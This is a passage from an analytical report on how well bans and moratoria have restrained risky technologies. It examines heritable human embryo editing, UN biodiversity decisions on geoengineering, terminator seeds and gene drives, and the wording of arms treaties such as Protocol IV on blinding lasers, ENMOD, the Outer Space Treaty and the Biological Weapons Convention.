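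The researchers targeted PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and HBG, which helps to make the haemoglobin that carries oxygen before birth. They changed both, sometimes in the same embryo, and found none of the widespread damage they had seen in 2020. But in some embryos the editor missed its target in some cells, leaving a mosaic of edited and unedited cells.

Mosaicism is a serious problem because it makes the obvious safety check unreliable. A clinic tests an embryo by removing a few cells and reading their DNA, but this sample represents the whole embryo only if all the cells are alike. In a mosaic, the sample may contain the correct edit while the cells that will form the heart or brain lack it or contain another mistake. Doctors could not discover this until the child was born, and perhaps not even then.

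Emre Seli of Yale called the experiment a conceptual advance, and Greg Neely of the University of Sydney thought it more careful and ethical than earlier attempts. The Stanford law professor Hank Greely worried that it might inspire wealthy people to try base editing on embryos. Alexis Komor, who helped to invent base editing, thought Egli's team might have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among scientists, and called the work a gateway to enhancement. Her claim about the agreement seems too harsh, since every summit had endorsed laboratory research on embryos. Her worry about enhancement is better founded. Nucleus Genomics, which sells genetic screening of embryos, supports the research, and lowering cholesterol is closer to enhancement than repairing a rare fatal mutation is.

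Egli said the technique was not ready for the clinic and that society should decide how to use it. Researchers outside Columbia use it too. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* shows one performing base editing at Kathy Niakan's laboratory in Cambridge, Britain.

### The American rider and South Africa's guidelines

A clause in a spending bill stops American companies from running trials that involve a heritable change to a human embryo. Since December 2015, Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to spend money on acknowledging applications for such trials, and a trial cannot lawfully start until the agency has received an application. A separate rule denies federal money to research that destroys embryos. Neither rule prevents a company from editing embryos in its own laboratory with private funds.

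The clause is effective, but it expires with each year's budget unless Congress renews it. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out, and the full committee restored it. If Congress omitted it for even one year, a company could apply to run a trial using edited embryos, though the trial would remain illegal unless the FDA judged it safe enough to begin.

South Africa shows how quickly national rules of this kind can change. In May 2024 its National Health Research Ethics Council adopted guidelines that set out a path for research on heritable editing, including possible clinical trials. They required a compelling scientific reason, a minister's permission and long-term monitoring of the children. *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law* (Thaldar, Soni and colleagues, 2025) praises these safeguards but concedes that the council consulted almost nobody except research ethics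 committees. Critics at home and abroad focused on the prospect of edited children, and in July 2025 the council repealed the guidelines and replaced them with an indefinite placeholder.

The critics also argued that heritable editing was already illegal in South Africa. The country's health act forbids manipulating the genetic material of embryos "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being". Thaldar and colleagues reply that the cloning phrase limits the whole prohibition, since otherwise ordinary IVF would be a crime. They are probably right about the wording, but they openly support a legal route to editing, so their claim that opponents won by misrepresenting the law deserves some caution. Even if the council's safeguards are sound, opponents have a good argument that it heard from too few people before opening the way to edited children.

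### What held and what did not

| Rule or appeal | Who it covers | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oviedo Convention, Article 13 | 31 European states | No known breach |
| 2015 appeal to stop editing embryos in laboratories | Researchers | Failed within weeks |
| Summit statements against edited births | Researchers everywhere | One known breach, with three children |
| China's 2003 rules | Clinics in China | Broken by He; criminal law since 2021 |
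| American spending clause | Trials that need FDA approval | No known breach; needs yearly renewal |
| 2019 and 2025 calls for a moratorium | Governments and researchers | No international agreement |

The prohibition on edited births has held fairly well. Only one team is known to have broken it, and no further breach has been confirmed in the seven years since the third child was born. But one breach by a small group was enough to produce irreversible results, so a low number of violations is less reassuring here than it would be for many weapons.

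The ban also deserves more credit than the declaration on cloning does. Cloned primates usually die before birth, which by itself would discourage most attempts. An embryo with a crude edit can become a living child, as He showed with only a handful of couples, and a skilled fertility clinic could probably have repeated the experiment at any time since. Fear of harming a child and the small number of patients who would benefit explain part of the restraint. But He went to prison, Rebrikov lost his government's support, and a well-funded company reportedly looked abroad for a more permissive jurisdiction. These cases suggest that rules have affected the actions of people who wanted to proceed.

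The one binding treaty deserves much less of the credit. No country bound by Article 13 has broken it, but most had no wish to, and Britain and Germany have done equally well without it. The nonbinding norm has reached more countries. Schennach cites a 2020 survey of 96 countries with relevant policies, in which 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy and none explicitly allowed it. A few of the 75, including the United Arab Emirates, allow for exceptions. The scientists' statements gave officials in countries such as Russia a common position to adopt when their own law was unclear, but they did not create most of the prohibitions, some of which are decades older.

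The treaty is harder to undo than national rules. South Africa's council repealed its guidelines about fourteen months after adopting them, without needing any other country's agreement, and the American clause expires within a year unless it is renewed. A party to the Oviedo Convention that wanted to allow heritable editing would have to persuade the other members to amend Article 13, or else give notice and leave the convention, giving up its protections for patients and research subjects as well. But the countries with most of the money and ambition in this field never accepted that constraint.

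### The case for editing and the case for waiting

A small number of couples have a strong claim to embryo editing, because it might be their only way to have a healthy child who is genetically their own. Most people who carry a genetic disease can use IVF instead, since a clinic can test several embryos and implant one that did not inherit the disease. This fails if every embryo will inherit it, which happens when both parents have the same recessive illness, such as cystic fibrosis, or when one parent has two copies of a dominant disease gene, such as the one for Huntington's. The group may grow a little as treatment improves because, as KSL points out, patients whose own cells have been repaired can still pass on the mutation.

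Thaldar and colleagues argue more broadly that if editing could make children resistant to infections such as HIV and tuberculosis, it would matter to far more people than a cure for rare diseases. About 8.5 million people in South Africa live with HIV, and tuberculosis killed some 56,000 there in 2023. They admit that such editing is speculative and technically remote. He Jiankui also used this argument, and the same reply applies, that drugs and prevention already work against HIV without risk to anyone's descendants.

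On present evidence, the case for waiting is clearly stronger. Its supporters point to the unsolved problem of mosaic embryos and to harm that might appear only in adulthood or in later generations. Animal studies can reduce this uncertainty but cannot remove it, so the first edited children would always be part of an experiment. The benefit is small for now, because couples who cannot use embryo testing can still adopt or use donated eggs or sperm.

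A separate dispute is whether the ban should be permanent or last only until there is better evidence. Vidalis defends Article 13 as a precaution against unknown risks, and argues that precaution should include research into those risks. He thinks states could reasonably amend the article if that research showed editing to be safe. Schennach wants the ban to stay even then, because future people cannot consent to the changes, rich families would benefit first, and medical uses would lead to enhancement. The consent argument is the weakest, since nobody consents to the genes they are born with. Enhancement is a more serious concern, because doctors and parents would have to keep deciding which conditions count as diseases, with companies eager to sell to them.

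Britain has already made one exception to its rule. In 2015 it allowed clinics to replace faulty mitochondria with those of a donor. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own, so girls born this way can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to their children. Schennach cites two researchers who argue that campaigners are now using the methods of persuasion that won this exception to seek approval for editing the rest of the genome. Doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births in July 2025, and all the babies were healthy at the time.

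If base editing becomes reliable, many scientists who supported a moratorium on safety grounds will have little reason to keep supporting it. The treaty would change more slowly, because an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the convention's committee and approval from the Council of Europe's ministers, and even then it binds only the countries that accept it. The ban could therefore last longest in the countries where the fewest people are trying to edit embryos.

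## Have UN biodiversity decisions restrained geoengineering and gene drives?

Almost every government has accepted the UN's biodiversity decisions on geoengineering and gene drives, but unlike the Oviedo Convention, these decisions are not legally binding.

### How the convention decides

The Convention on Biological Diversity dates from 1992 and has 196 parties, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 February 2026* (2026). They include every member of the United Nations except the United States. President Clinton signed the treaty in 1993, but the Senate never voted on it, so American diplomats attend its meetings as observers.

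The parties never agreed on a rule for voting on matters of substance, so they decide by consensus, meaning that a text passes if nobody formally objects. Drafters put disputed words in square brackets and bargain over them. Down To Earth's *Panama meeting* reports that the convention's scientific advisers ended a five-day session in October 2025 with drafts still full of brackets. The simplest way to remove a bracket is to delete the words inside it. At the 2026 conference in Yerevan, for example, the Armenian presidency got an agreement on speeding up conservation partly by dropping a passage on harmful subsidies, according to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *CBD-COP17* (2026).

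A decision can be adopted by consensus without every country's support. In December 2022, the Democratic Republic of the Congo said it could not support the text of the current global biodiversity framework, and shortly afterwards the Chinese president of the conference declared the framework adopted.

A decision is not binding in itself, but it can refer to duties already in the convention. Article 3 makes states responsible for preventing activities under their control from damaging the environment elsewhere. Under Article 14, they must, as far as possible, assess projects that may seriously harm biodiversity. A government that ignored a decision might still have to explain how it had complied with these articles.

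### Sterile seeds

In March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and the cotton seed company Delta and Pine Land obtained a patent on a way to stop farmers replanting seed from their own harvest. Before selling the seed, the company would treat it with a chemical that activated a set of inserted genes. The crop would grow normally, but its seeds would make a toxin and fail to germinate. The campaign organisation now called ETC Group named the technique "Terminator", and it caused particular alarm in developing countries, where many farmers save seed.

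At their May 2000 meeting in Nairobi, the parties recommended that governments not approve field tests of these seeds until scientific data could justify the tests. They also recommended keeping the seeds off the market until researchers had assessed the effects on wildlife, food security and health. The recommendation did not restrict laboratory work, but it made no exception for small field trials.

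Campaigners call this a de facto moratorium. In 2006, Australia, Canada and New Zealand tried to add wording that would let each government judge applications case by case. Brazil, India and many other developing countries refused, so the original text was kept.

No company has ever sold such seeds. But public anger had led Monsanto, which was trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, to promise publicly in October 1999 not to commercialise them, seven months before the parties acted. The decision may have made the promise harder to abandon later, as did national laws against the seeds in India and Brazil.

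### Iron in the ocean

A shortage of iron limits plankton growth across roughly a third of the ocean. Adding iron makes the plankton bloom, and when they die some of them sink, taking carbon with them. In 2007 the Californian company Planktos planned to spread up to 100 tonnes of iron near the Galápagos Islands and sell carbon credits for the result. It gave up in February 2008 because it had run out of money, after protests damaged its reputation. Other companies were still interested.

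In May 2008, at a conference in Bonn, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to allow no ocean fertilisation until there was an adequate scientific basis for it and a global system to control it. They exempted small scientific studies in coastal waters that were not used to sell carbon credits. Germany's environment minister, Sigmar Gabriel, welcomed the outcome as a de facto moratorium. Oceanographers complained that the exemption was of little use to them because most iron-poor water is far from any coast.

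Germany had done most to promote the Bonn decision, but the decision delayed a German experiment by only a few weeks. In January 2009 the German research ship Polarstern left Cape Town to fertilise a patch of the Southern Ocean in a joint experiment with India. Gabriel's ministry objected that this would violate the decision. The research ministry suspended the experiment, asked for expert reviews and then allowed it to go ahead. The scientists fertilised about 300 square kilometres, but small crustaceans ate much of the resulting algal bloom and little carbon sank.

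The Bonn decision did not stop a much larger release in July 2012, when Russ George, who had run Planktos, worked with a company from the indigenous Haida village of Old Massett to put about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific off western Canada. The villagers had voted to finance the project in the hope of bringing back salmon. The Guardian revealed it that October, while the convention's parties were meeting in India. Canadian officials searched the company's offices in 2013 but have never announced any charges. They were investigating a possible breach of Canada's own law on dumping at sea, which, unlike the Bonn decision, carries penalties.

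### The London Protocol amendment

Canada's dumping law implements the London Protocol, a 1996 treaty on waste disposal at sea. The treaty's members had been addressing ocean fertilisation at the same time as members of the biodiversity convention. In 2008 they adopted a non-binding resolution against all fertilisation except legitimate scientific research. In October 2013 they adopted an amendment, proposed by Australia, Nigeria and South Korea, that would make this rule binding.

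Under the amendment, states may not allow anyone to put material into the sea for the types of marine geoengineering it lists, unless the list provides for permits. The only type listed is ocean fertilisation, and only research can qualify for a permit. Governments can add other techniques.

The amendment takes effect only after two-thirds of the protocol's more than 50 members accept it. That means over 30 acceptances, but by 2024 only six countries had accepted it: Britain, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway. Many governments would need to change their own laws, and they have probably felt little urgency because the companies that alarmed them in 2007 had mostly disappeared. Commercial interest has since moved to other methods, such as adding alkaline minerals to seawater so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide. The amendment would not cover these methods unless the members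 listed them.

### Reflecting sunlight

By 2010 some scientists were seriously considering a more drastic idea, using aircraft to spread reflective particles in the stratosphere to cool the planet, as large volcanic eruptions do for a year or two. Britain's Royal Society had recommended research on geoengineering in September 2009, and the failure of the Copenhagen climate summit that December made the subject seem more urgent. ETC Group campaigned for a ban, with support from many developing countries.

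In Nagoya in October 2010, the parties extended the reasoning of the Bonn decision to all geoengineering that might affect biodiversity. They said that none should take place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it and governments had considered the environmental, social and cultural risks. They exempted small studies in a "controlled setting" if these were needed to gather specific data and had passed an environmental assessment.

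This wording is firm, but it appears in a list of guidance that governments are only invited "to consider" in light of their national circumstances. The convention's secretariat acknowledged in a 2012 study that the language was not legally binding. Campaigners still describe it as a ban with conditions, and a statement in Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering decision one of a small number of positives from otherwise frustrating* (2024) uses the phrase "de facto moratorium". Hassan (2024) writes in *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity* that the decision "discourages" large-scale geoengineering, which describes the 2010 text more accurately.

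The parties strengthened the wording from "invite to consider" to "urge" in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024. They reaffirmed both texts by consensus and urged governments to ensure their implementation, according to ETC Group's *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024).

### From SCoPEx to start-ups

The best-known attempt at an outdoor experiment was SCoPEx, a Harvard plan to fly a balloon to about 20 kilometres, release up to two kilograms of mineral dust and measure how the particles behaved. The quantity was far too small to affect the climate, so the experiment could plausibly have qualified for the 2010 exception, although it is debatable whether the open stratosphere is a controlled setting.

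The team planned a first flight from northern Sweden in 2021 to test only the equipment. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology was too dangerous to develop. The project's own advisory committee then recommended waiting until the Swedish public had been heard. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without releasing anything.

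In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, a small American company, launched two balloons in Mexico without asking permission. They carried a few grams of sulphur dioxide, and the company began selling "cooling credits". In January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, citing the biodiversity convention's 2010 moratorium among its reasons. This is the clearest case of a government using the moratorium against a company. Make Sunsets moved its launches to the United States.

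Funding for the field has grown since then. In May 2025 ARIA, a British government research agency, announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments. Britain is a party to the convention and presumably thinks the exception covers these experiments. That October, Stardust, an American-Israeli start-up, raised $60 million to develop reflective particles that it hopes to sell to governments.

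Attempts to address geoengineering elsewhere in the UN have failed. Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly for an assessment of geoengineering in 2019 and for an expert group on solar geoengineering in 2024, but withdrew both proposals. The United States and Saudi Arabia were the main opponents in 2019. In 2024, African governments were among those that wanted an agreement not to use the technology, and they feared that an expert group would make it more respectable. The assembly met again in December 2025 and adopted no resolution on geoengineering.

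### Gene drives

An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive cuts the matching chromosome and copies itself into the gap, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. It can therefore spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. In September 2018 a team at Imperial College London reported a drive that made female malaria mosquitoes infertile if they inherited two copies. It wiped out caged populations within 11 generations.

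The convention's parties met in Egypt two months later to consider a draft that would have asked governments to refrain from releasing such organisms. Bolivia and many campaign groups supported it. African governments, which had most to gain from a new way to fight malaria, did not want to rule the technology out. The final decision calls on governments to consider a release, even an experimental one, only after case-by-case risk assessment and with measures in place to limit harm. Where appropriate, they should also seek or obtain the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected.

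Both sides claimed to have won. In *Target 17* (2022), the CBD Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, maintains that consent to releasing gene drive organisms must be given at a global level. The decision requires less than that. It refers to affected communities, leaves much to national law and lets a government seek consent without obtaining it. Of the four decisions, it is the hardest to call a moratorium, because a country that meets the conditions may release the organisms immediately.

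The convention also has a binding supplement, the Cartagena Protocol, which covers the movement of living modified organisms across borders and has 173 parties, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. In 2024 its members adopted voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research welcomed the guidance as useful to regulators and researchers in its *CBD COP 16 Outcome statement* (2024).

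Campaigners were less happy with what happened to the convention's wider work on synthetic biology, the field of redesigning organisms, which includes gene drives. Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2024), in *COP16*, complain that the parties did not explicitly continue a process set up in 2022 to monitor and assess new developments.

### Mosquitoes in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, a research group funded mainly by the Gates Foundation, hopes to eventually use gene drives in Africa. It began in Burkina Faso with simpler modified mosquitoes. In July 2019, with the national biosafety agency's approval, it released several thousand sterile males in the village of Bana. In August 2025, it released a second strain, whose offspring are mostly male. Neither strain contained a gene drive, so the 2018 conditions did not apply.

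Within two weeks of the second release, Burkina Faso's military government ordered the project to stop, overriding its own regulator, which had approved the work. Local groups had long opposed the project, and hostile stories about foreign-funded mosquitoes had spread online. This was a political decision about a foreign project, and the government would probably have made it even if the convention had never discussed gene drives.

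There is still no known release of a gene drive organism into the wild. *Malaria control* (2026), an article by the news service SciDev.Net, described gene drive research in November as "nearing Africa". The *CBD SBSTTA 28 Position Paper on Synthetic Biology* (2026) says the technology is still largely at the proof-of-concept stage for controlling invasive species. The paper comes from the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, which supports the research and has no obvious reason to understate its progress.

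### The votes and talks of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, opponents turned to the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, for a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species. The IUCN's congress in Abu Dhabi narrowly rejected the moratorium and instead adopted a policy that allows case-by-case judgement. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology* reports that gene drive researchers welcomed the outcome. A moratorium would not have bound any government, but it would have given opponents the support of the world's largest conservation body.

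The same dispute then moved to the biodiversity convention. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), the draft its scientific advisers sent to Yerevan on 1 August, contained a bracketed paragraph on taking a precautionary approach. One option would have created a new expert group, perhaps to study how AI is being combined with synthetic biology, and another stated that no new group was necessary. Third World Network, which is critical of the technology, noted that the August meeting had left the major differences unresolved. The draft's main paragraphs referred to the 2018 decision without reopening its conditions on gene drives.

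The Yerevan conference closed on 31 October 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts, unlike in Cali, where the talks overran and too few delegates stayed to continue. CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) confirms that the parties adopted a decision on synthetic biology, but does not describe its terms or mention geoengineering. The conference postponed safeguards against environmental harm from climate projects, according to a CBD Alliance statement in Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026). The 2024 reaffirmation is therefore still the convention's most recent known statement on geoengineering.

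### Soft law, or money and public opposition?

Nobody is cooling the planet, selling sterile seeds or releasing gene drives. People who credit the biodiversity decisions can point to Mexico's announcement, Germany's hesitation over the Polarstern and a decline in research. Scientists carried out 13 iron fertilization experiments at sea between 1993 and 2009, then none for at least a decade. A funder considering another would have known that nearly every government had come out against it, and if the funder quietly turned the project down, there would be no record of it.

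But disappointing results could explain the same decline, since the Polarstern experiment stored little carbon. The companies' retreats are also weak evidence that the decisions worked, because Monsanto had promised not to sell sterile seeds, and Planktos had run out of money, before the parties adopted the relevant texts. Two projects stopped later, but the decisions arguably allowed one, SCoPEx, and did not cover the other, in Burkina Faso. Local opposition better explains why both stopped.

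The United States is a rough comparison, because it never joined the convention and has many of the researchers and companies in these fields. It has not deployed solar geoengineering or released gene drives either. Tennessee and Florida outlawed geoengineering without needing a UN decision, partly because of false beliefs about aircraft trails. The UN decisions may still have influenced American scientists, who care what colleagues and funders abroad think, but the comparison suggests that cost, technical difficulty and public hostility would have prevented most of this activity anyway.

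The decisions seem to have mattered most when an official already wanted to stop something and needed a reason. Mexico used the 2010 text this way, much as Russia's health ministry used the WHO's position on edited embryos. Opponents of a project can also use the texts, so public opposition and soft law are not entirely separate causes. But no case shows a decision stopping a well-funded project that had its own government's support. The closest case, the Polarstern expedition, went ahead.

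Britain's outdoor experiments and Stardust's fundraising suggest that money is becoming less of an obstacle to solar geoengineering. The UN decisions will be hard to weaken because one determined party can block any change, as the 2006 attempt to loosen the rule on sterile seeds showed. A government that wants to go further would find it easier to interpret the research exception broadly than to change the text.

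## How did these bans define what they forbade?

The 2010 geoengineering decision does not define "controlled setting," the term that determines whether an outdoor test like SCoPEx breaks it. The scope of the binding treaties also depends on a few words. Their drafters defined what they forbade by its construction, its intended use, its location, the harm it does, the user's aim, or simply the act itself.

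| What the definition attaches to | Example | Operative words | A case outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | St Petersburg Declaration, 1868 | Explosive, "below 400 grammes" | An artillery shell |
| Design purpose | Protocol IV, 1995 | "specifically designed" to blind | A rangefinder that blinds by accident |
| Place | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | "place in orbit" | A space weapon in storage on the ground |
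| Effect | ENMOD, 1977 | "widespread, long-lasting or severe" | A brief local shower that does little harm |
| Aim | Oviedo Convention, 1997 | "aim" | Chemotherapy that alters sperm |
| Act | Hague balloon declaration, 1899 | "launching of projectiles" from balloons or by similar new methods | A shell from a gun on the ground |

The balloon declaration shows how broad a ban on an act can be. A pilot who drops a bomb violates it regardless of the bomb's purpose or who it hits. Its phrase about similar new methods would also cover a drone dropping a grenade, though probably not a missile fired from the ground, which is more like a gun than a balloon. Governments accepted this broad wording for only five years.

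### Bullets, gas shells and lasers

The 400-gramme limit of 1868 is easy to apply, since anyone can weigh a bullet, but it no longer matches practice. Explosive 20-millimetre shells, which air forces made standard in fighter cannon, weigh far less than 400 grammes and so violate the wording of the declaration. Governments accept them because pilots fire them at machines, and now generally understand the rule as a ban on bullets that explode inside a person.

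The 1899 declaration on gas covered only projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread it. In October 1914, German gunners fired shells at Neuve-Chapelle that held both shrapnel and an irritant powder. Because the shrapnel could wound people, spreading the irritant was not the shells' sole object.

Protocol IV nearly had the same loophole. The Pentagon's wording covered lasers "specifically designed" to blind, and Doswald-Beck recalls that delegates disagreed about what this meant. The Americans said it included lasers with other functions besides blinding. France thought it meant only lasers with no other function, and Britain preferred the word "primarily". The ICRC persuaded the delegates to write the American explanation into the text. Article 1 of the United Nations' *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use* (1995) therefore covers weapons designed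 to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", so a manufacturer cannot escape the ban by adding a second use.

Suppose a tank crew aims a laser rangefinder at an enemy truck and the beam permanently blinds the driver. Article 1 of the protocol on blinding laser weapons does not apply, because nobody designed the rangefinder to blind people. Article 3 confirms this by excluding blindness that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use. Under Article 2, the crew's government must still take "all feasible precautions", including training. Some delegates thought these could include buying eye-safe rangefinders. This duty falls on the government, as Britain and the United States had wanted, so the gunner has not broken the protocol.

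The rangefinder is still a lawful device if the gunner deliberately aims it at the driver's face, and no article plainly forbids the act. The ICRC had proposed a rule that would have forbidden it: "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited". Several governments would not ban blinding without naming a type of weapon. Germany then suggested a ban on ordering soldiers to blind people, but China objected that this would not cover a soldier acting on his own initiative. Doswald-Beck concludes that Article 2 at least prevents commanders from giving such orders. A US Army legal memorandum of November 1995, which Peters describes, was more permissive, on the grounds that states had not agreed that blinding an individual enemy with a laser was illegal. Defense Secretary Perry rejected this view in May 1996, but his reply concerned weapons designed to blind, so it does not settle whether a soldier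 may blind someone with a rangefinder.

A wider gap concerns lasers aimed at binoculars. A laser aimed at a camera can destroy its sensor, but one aimed at binoculars passes through the glass into the eye behind it. Doswald-Beck and Peters both argue that this blindness cannot be "incidental" under Article 3, because the beam injures the soldier without first damaging the binoculars. They are right, but Article 3 only makes exceptions to the ban, and the ban itself may not cover the weapon. Article 1 concerns weapons designed to blind "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The American delegation said it had included this phrase to leave out systems for countering optics. A company could therefore build a laser to blind people through their binoculars and claim that Article 1 does not apply, even though the same beam would probably blind an unaided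 eye at closer range.

A dazzler falls outside the ban because its designers intend the effect to wear off. *Laser Dazzler Effects and Applications* (2023), a briefing from the Pentagon's Joint Intermediate Force Capabilities Office, takes this view but adds that each new device may need its own review. The American safety limit is 2.5 milliwatts per square centimetre for a quarter of a second. Several American services use 250-milliwatt dazzlers. If the light is evenly spread, the beam reaches this limit where it is about 11 centimetres wide, and exceeds it closer to the device, where the beam is narrower. Some designs reduce the danger by measuring the distance to the target and widening the beam to suit. If a soldier uses a dazzler too close to someone and burns a retina, the weapon remains lawful, and the legal question is whether the government took feasible precautions.

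Even a serious eye injury may not count as blindness under the protocol on blinding laser weapons. Article 4 requires an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, which it equates with vision worse than 20/200 using both eyes (20/200 means seeing from 20 feet what others can see from 200). A soldier who loses one eye but can see well with the other is therefore not blind under the protocol. Professor Marshall, an expert on laser injuries, told delegates that the scale measures blurring, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. A few delegations insisted on a number anyway, and one said its weapons designers needed it.

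The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) favours defining weapons by function and effect instead of by category. It cites the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons, which covers only munitions "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people. Governments have argued for years about munitions that burn people but have another main purpose, such as making smoke. The article also holds up Protocol IV, which bans blinding lasers, as a model, but that protocol relies on a design test too. Protocol IV applies even if blinding is only "one of their combat functions", which may partly explain why the two protocols have fared differently, but armies also had much more use for smoke shells than for blinding lasers.

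### ENMOD and a flooded valley

A test based on effects avoids arguments about what a device is for, but someone has to measure the harm. The understandings that accompany ENMOD, printed in full in the United Nations Treaty Series, define its three thresholds:

- Widespread effects cover an area "on the scale of several hundred square kilometres".
- Long-lasting effects continue for months, or approximately a season.
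- Severe effects do serious or significant harm to people, the economy, natural resources or other assets, or seriously disrupt them.

The 1976 Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) covers techniques with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, and meeting one of these conditions is enough. According to the ICRC's *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026), the technique must also be used for a hostile purpose and damage another party to the treaty. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions uses similar words but requires all three conditions. It bans methods of warfare whose users intend or should expect "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to nature, even if that damage is a side effect. To avoid confusion, the understandings that accompany ENMOD state that their definitions apply only to that treaty.

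If a party to ENMOD seeded clouds over a neighbour's valley for three weeks before the harvest, the extra rain might flood 60 square kilometres for a few days, ruin the crops and drown 40 people. The flood would be too small to count as widespread and too short to count as long-lasting. But the deaths and the lost harvest would make its effects severe, so the attack would be illegal.

If the same rain only muddied the valley's road and delayed army trucks for two weeks, it would seem to meet none of the three thresholds. But another understanding lists "changes in weather patterns", including clouds and precipitation, among the phenomena that hostile techniques could cause. It adds that all the listed phenomena, when an attacker produces them, "would result, or could reasonably be expected to result" in damage above the threshold. Under that wording, causing the rain might still be illegal.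 The attacker could reply that a few wet weeks in one valley are not a change in weather patterns.

The legal weight of the understandings is also unclear. UNODA describes them as an integral part of the convention, but also as part of the negotiating record and not incorporated into the text. Argentina objected to them in 1976 and said it could not accept the draft, but when it joined in 1987, it declared that it would interpret the treaty according to them.

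ENMOD's second test is that the attacker must have deliberately manipulated "natural processes". Jarose illustrates the usual narrow reading with two attacks on a mountain. Setting off a volcano by some scientific technique might violate the treaty, but bombing the slope to start a landslide would not, even if both did the same damage. She finds this distinction hard to defend.

### Less than one orbit

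The parties to the Outer Space Treaty promise not to "place in orbit" objects carrying nuclear weapons, or to "station such weapons in outer space in any other manner". Defenders of the Soviet fractional orbital missile, whose warhead would have come down before completing an orbit, can point out that "place" and "station" both suggest leaving something in space. The phrase "in any other manner" also supports this reading, because it implies that placing a weapon in orbit is one way of stationing it, and a flight of under 90 minutes is too short to count as stationing.

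However, the article sets no minimum time in orbit. A warhead that would keep circling unless a rocket brought it down is in orbit in the ordinary sense.

American officials disagreed about this in 1967, as The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?* recounts. McNamara argued that the tests were lawful because they did not complete an orbit and carried no warhead, and because the treaty did not ban developing weapons. State Department officials, who had received no warning of his announcement, objected internally that nothing in the treaty limited it to full orbits. They were overruled, and the department then went further than McNamara, concluding that even a test with a nuclear warhead would have been lawful because the treaty was aimed at weapons kept in orbit more permanently. A warhead that circled the Earth twice would be illegal by McNamara's reasoning but perhaps not by the department's.

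The administration probably based its reading more on diplomacy than on the text, since it needed Soviet help to finish the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the reading has lasted. When President Putin presented a missile in 2018 that could apparently reach the United States over the South Pole, the State Department accused Russia of violating a different treaty and did not mention Article IV. *The Outer Space Treaty's Constraints on Certain Military Activities* (2023), from the legal blog Ground Based Space Matters, concludes that the ban clearly covers full orbits and that two major space powers seem to consider fractional orbits lawful, though this is open to argument.

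### Heritable changes that nobody aimed at

Under Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, the legality of a genetic intervention depends on what the doctor is trying to do. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy can alter a patient's eggs or sperm, and the convention's explanatory report says the article does not rule out treatments with such side effects. A ban on every heritable change would have outlawed these common cancer treatments.

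The same reasoning protects gene therapy. Suppose a doctor injects viruses that carry a working gene to a patient's liver, and a few of them reach the testes and change some sperm. The doctor has not broken Article 13, because the aim was to treat the liver. This is probably true even if the doctor knew the sperm might be changed, since foreseeing a result is different from aiming at it.

A fertility clinic would have a weak case for using this exception to edit an embryo, even if it said that it aimed only to cure the future child and that any change in the grandchildren was a side effect. An edit made that early will usually reach the child's own eggs or sperm. The Council of Europe's 2022 clarification also rules out using edited embryos for procreation, whatever the clinic's reasons.

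### Weapons that did not exist in 1972

Two treaties signed in 1972 tried to cover technology that nobody had yet invented, in opposite ways. The Biological Weapons Convention defines what it forbids by purpose rather than by a list of germs. Article I bans developing, producing or keeping any biological agent or toxin, whatever its origin, of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. A vaccine laboratory may keep a few grams of anthrax but not a tonne, because no vaccine research needs that much. The test applies automatically to new organisms, and the parties have repeatedly confirmed that it covers genetic engineering.

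The test is harder to apply when people disagree about the purpose. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, to learn how to defend against it. The convention's clause on germs allows protective work. Its clause on bombs and other equipment has no such exception, but it covers only equipment "designed" to use germs "for hostile purposes". Some American officials thought the project broke the treaty, while others thought a copy built for study had no hostile purpose.

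The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Article II describes such a defence as a system to counter missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V, in NTI's summary, prohibited developing, testing or deploying these systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The negotiators knew that lasers might one day do the same job, so they added Agreed Statement D, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. The statement covers future systems "based on other physical principles" and commits the two governments to discuss specific limits on them.

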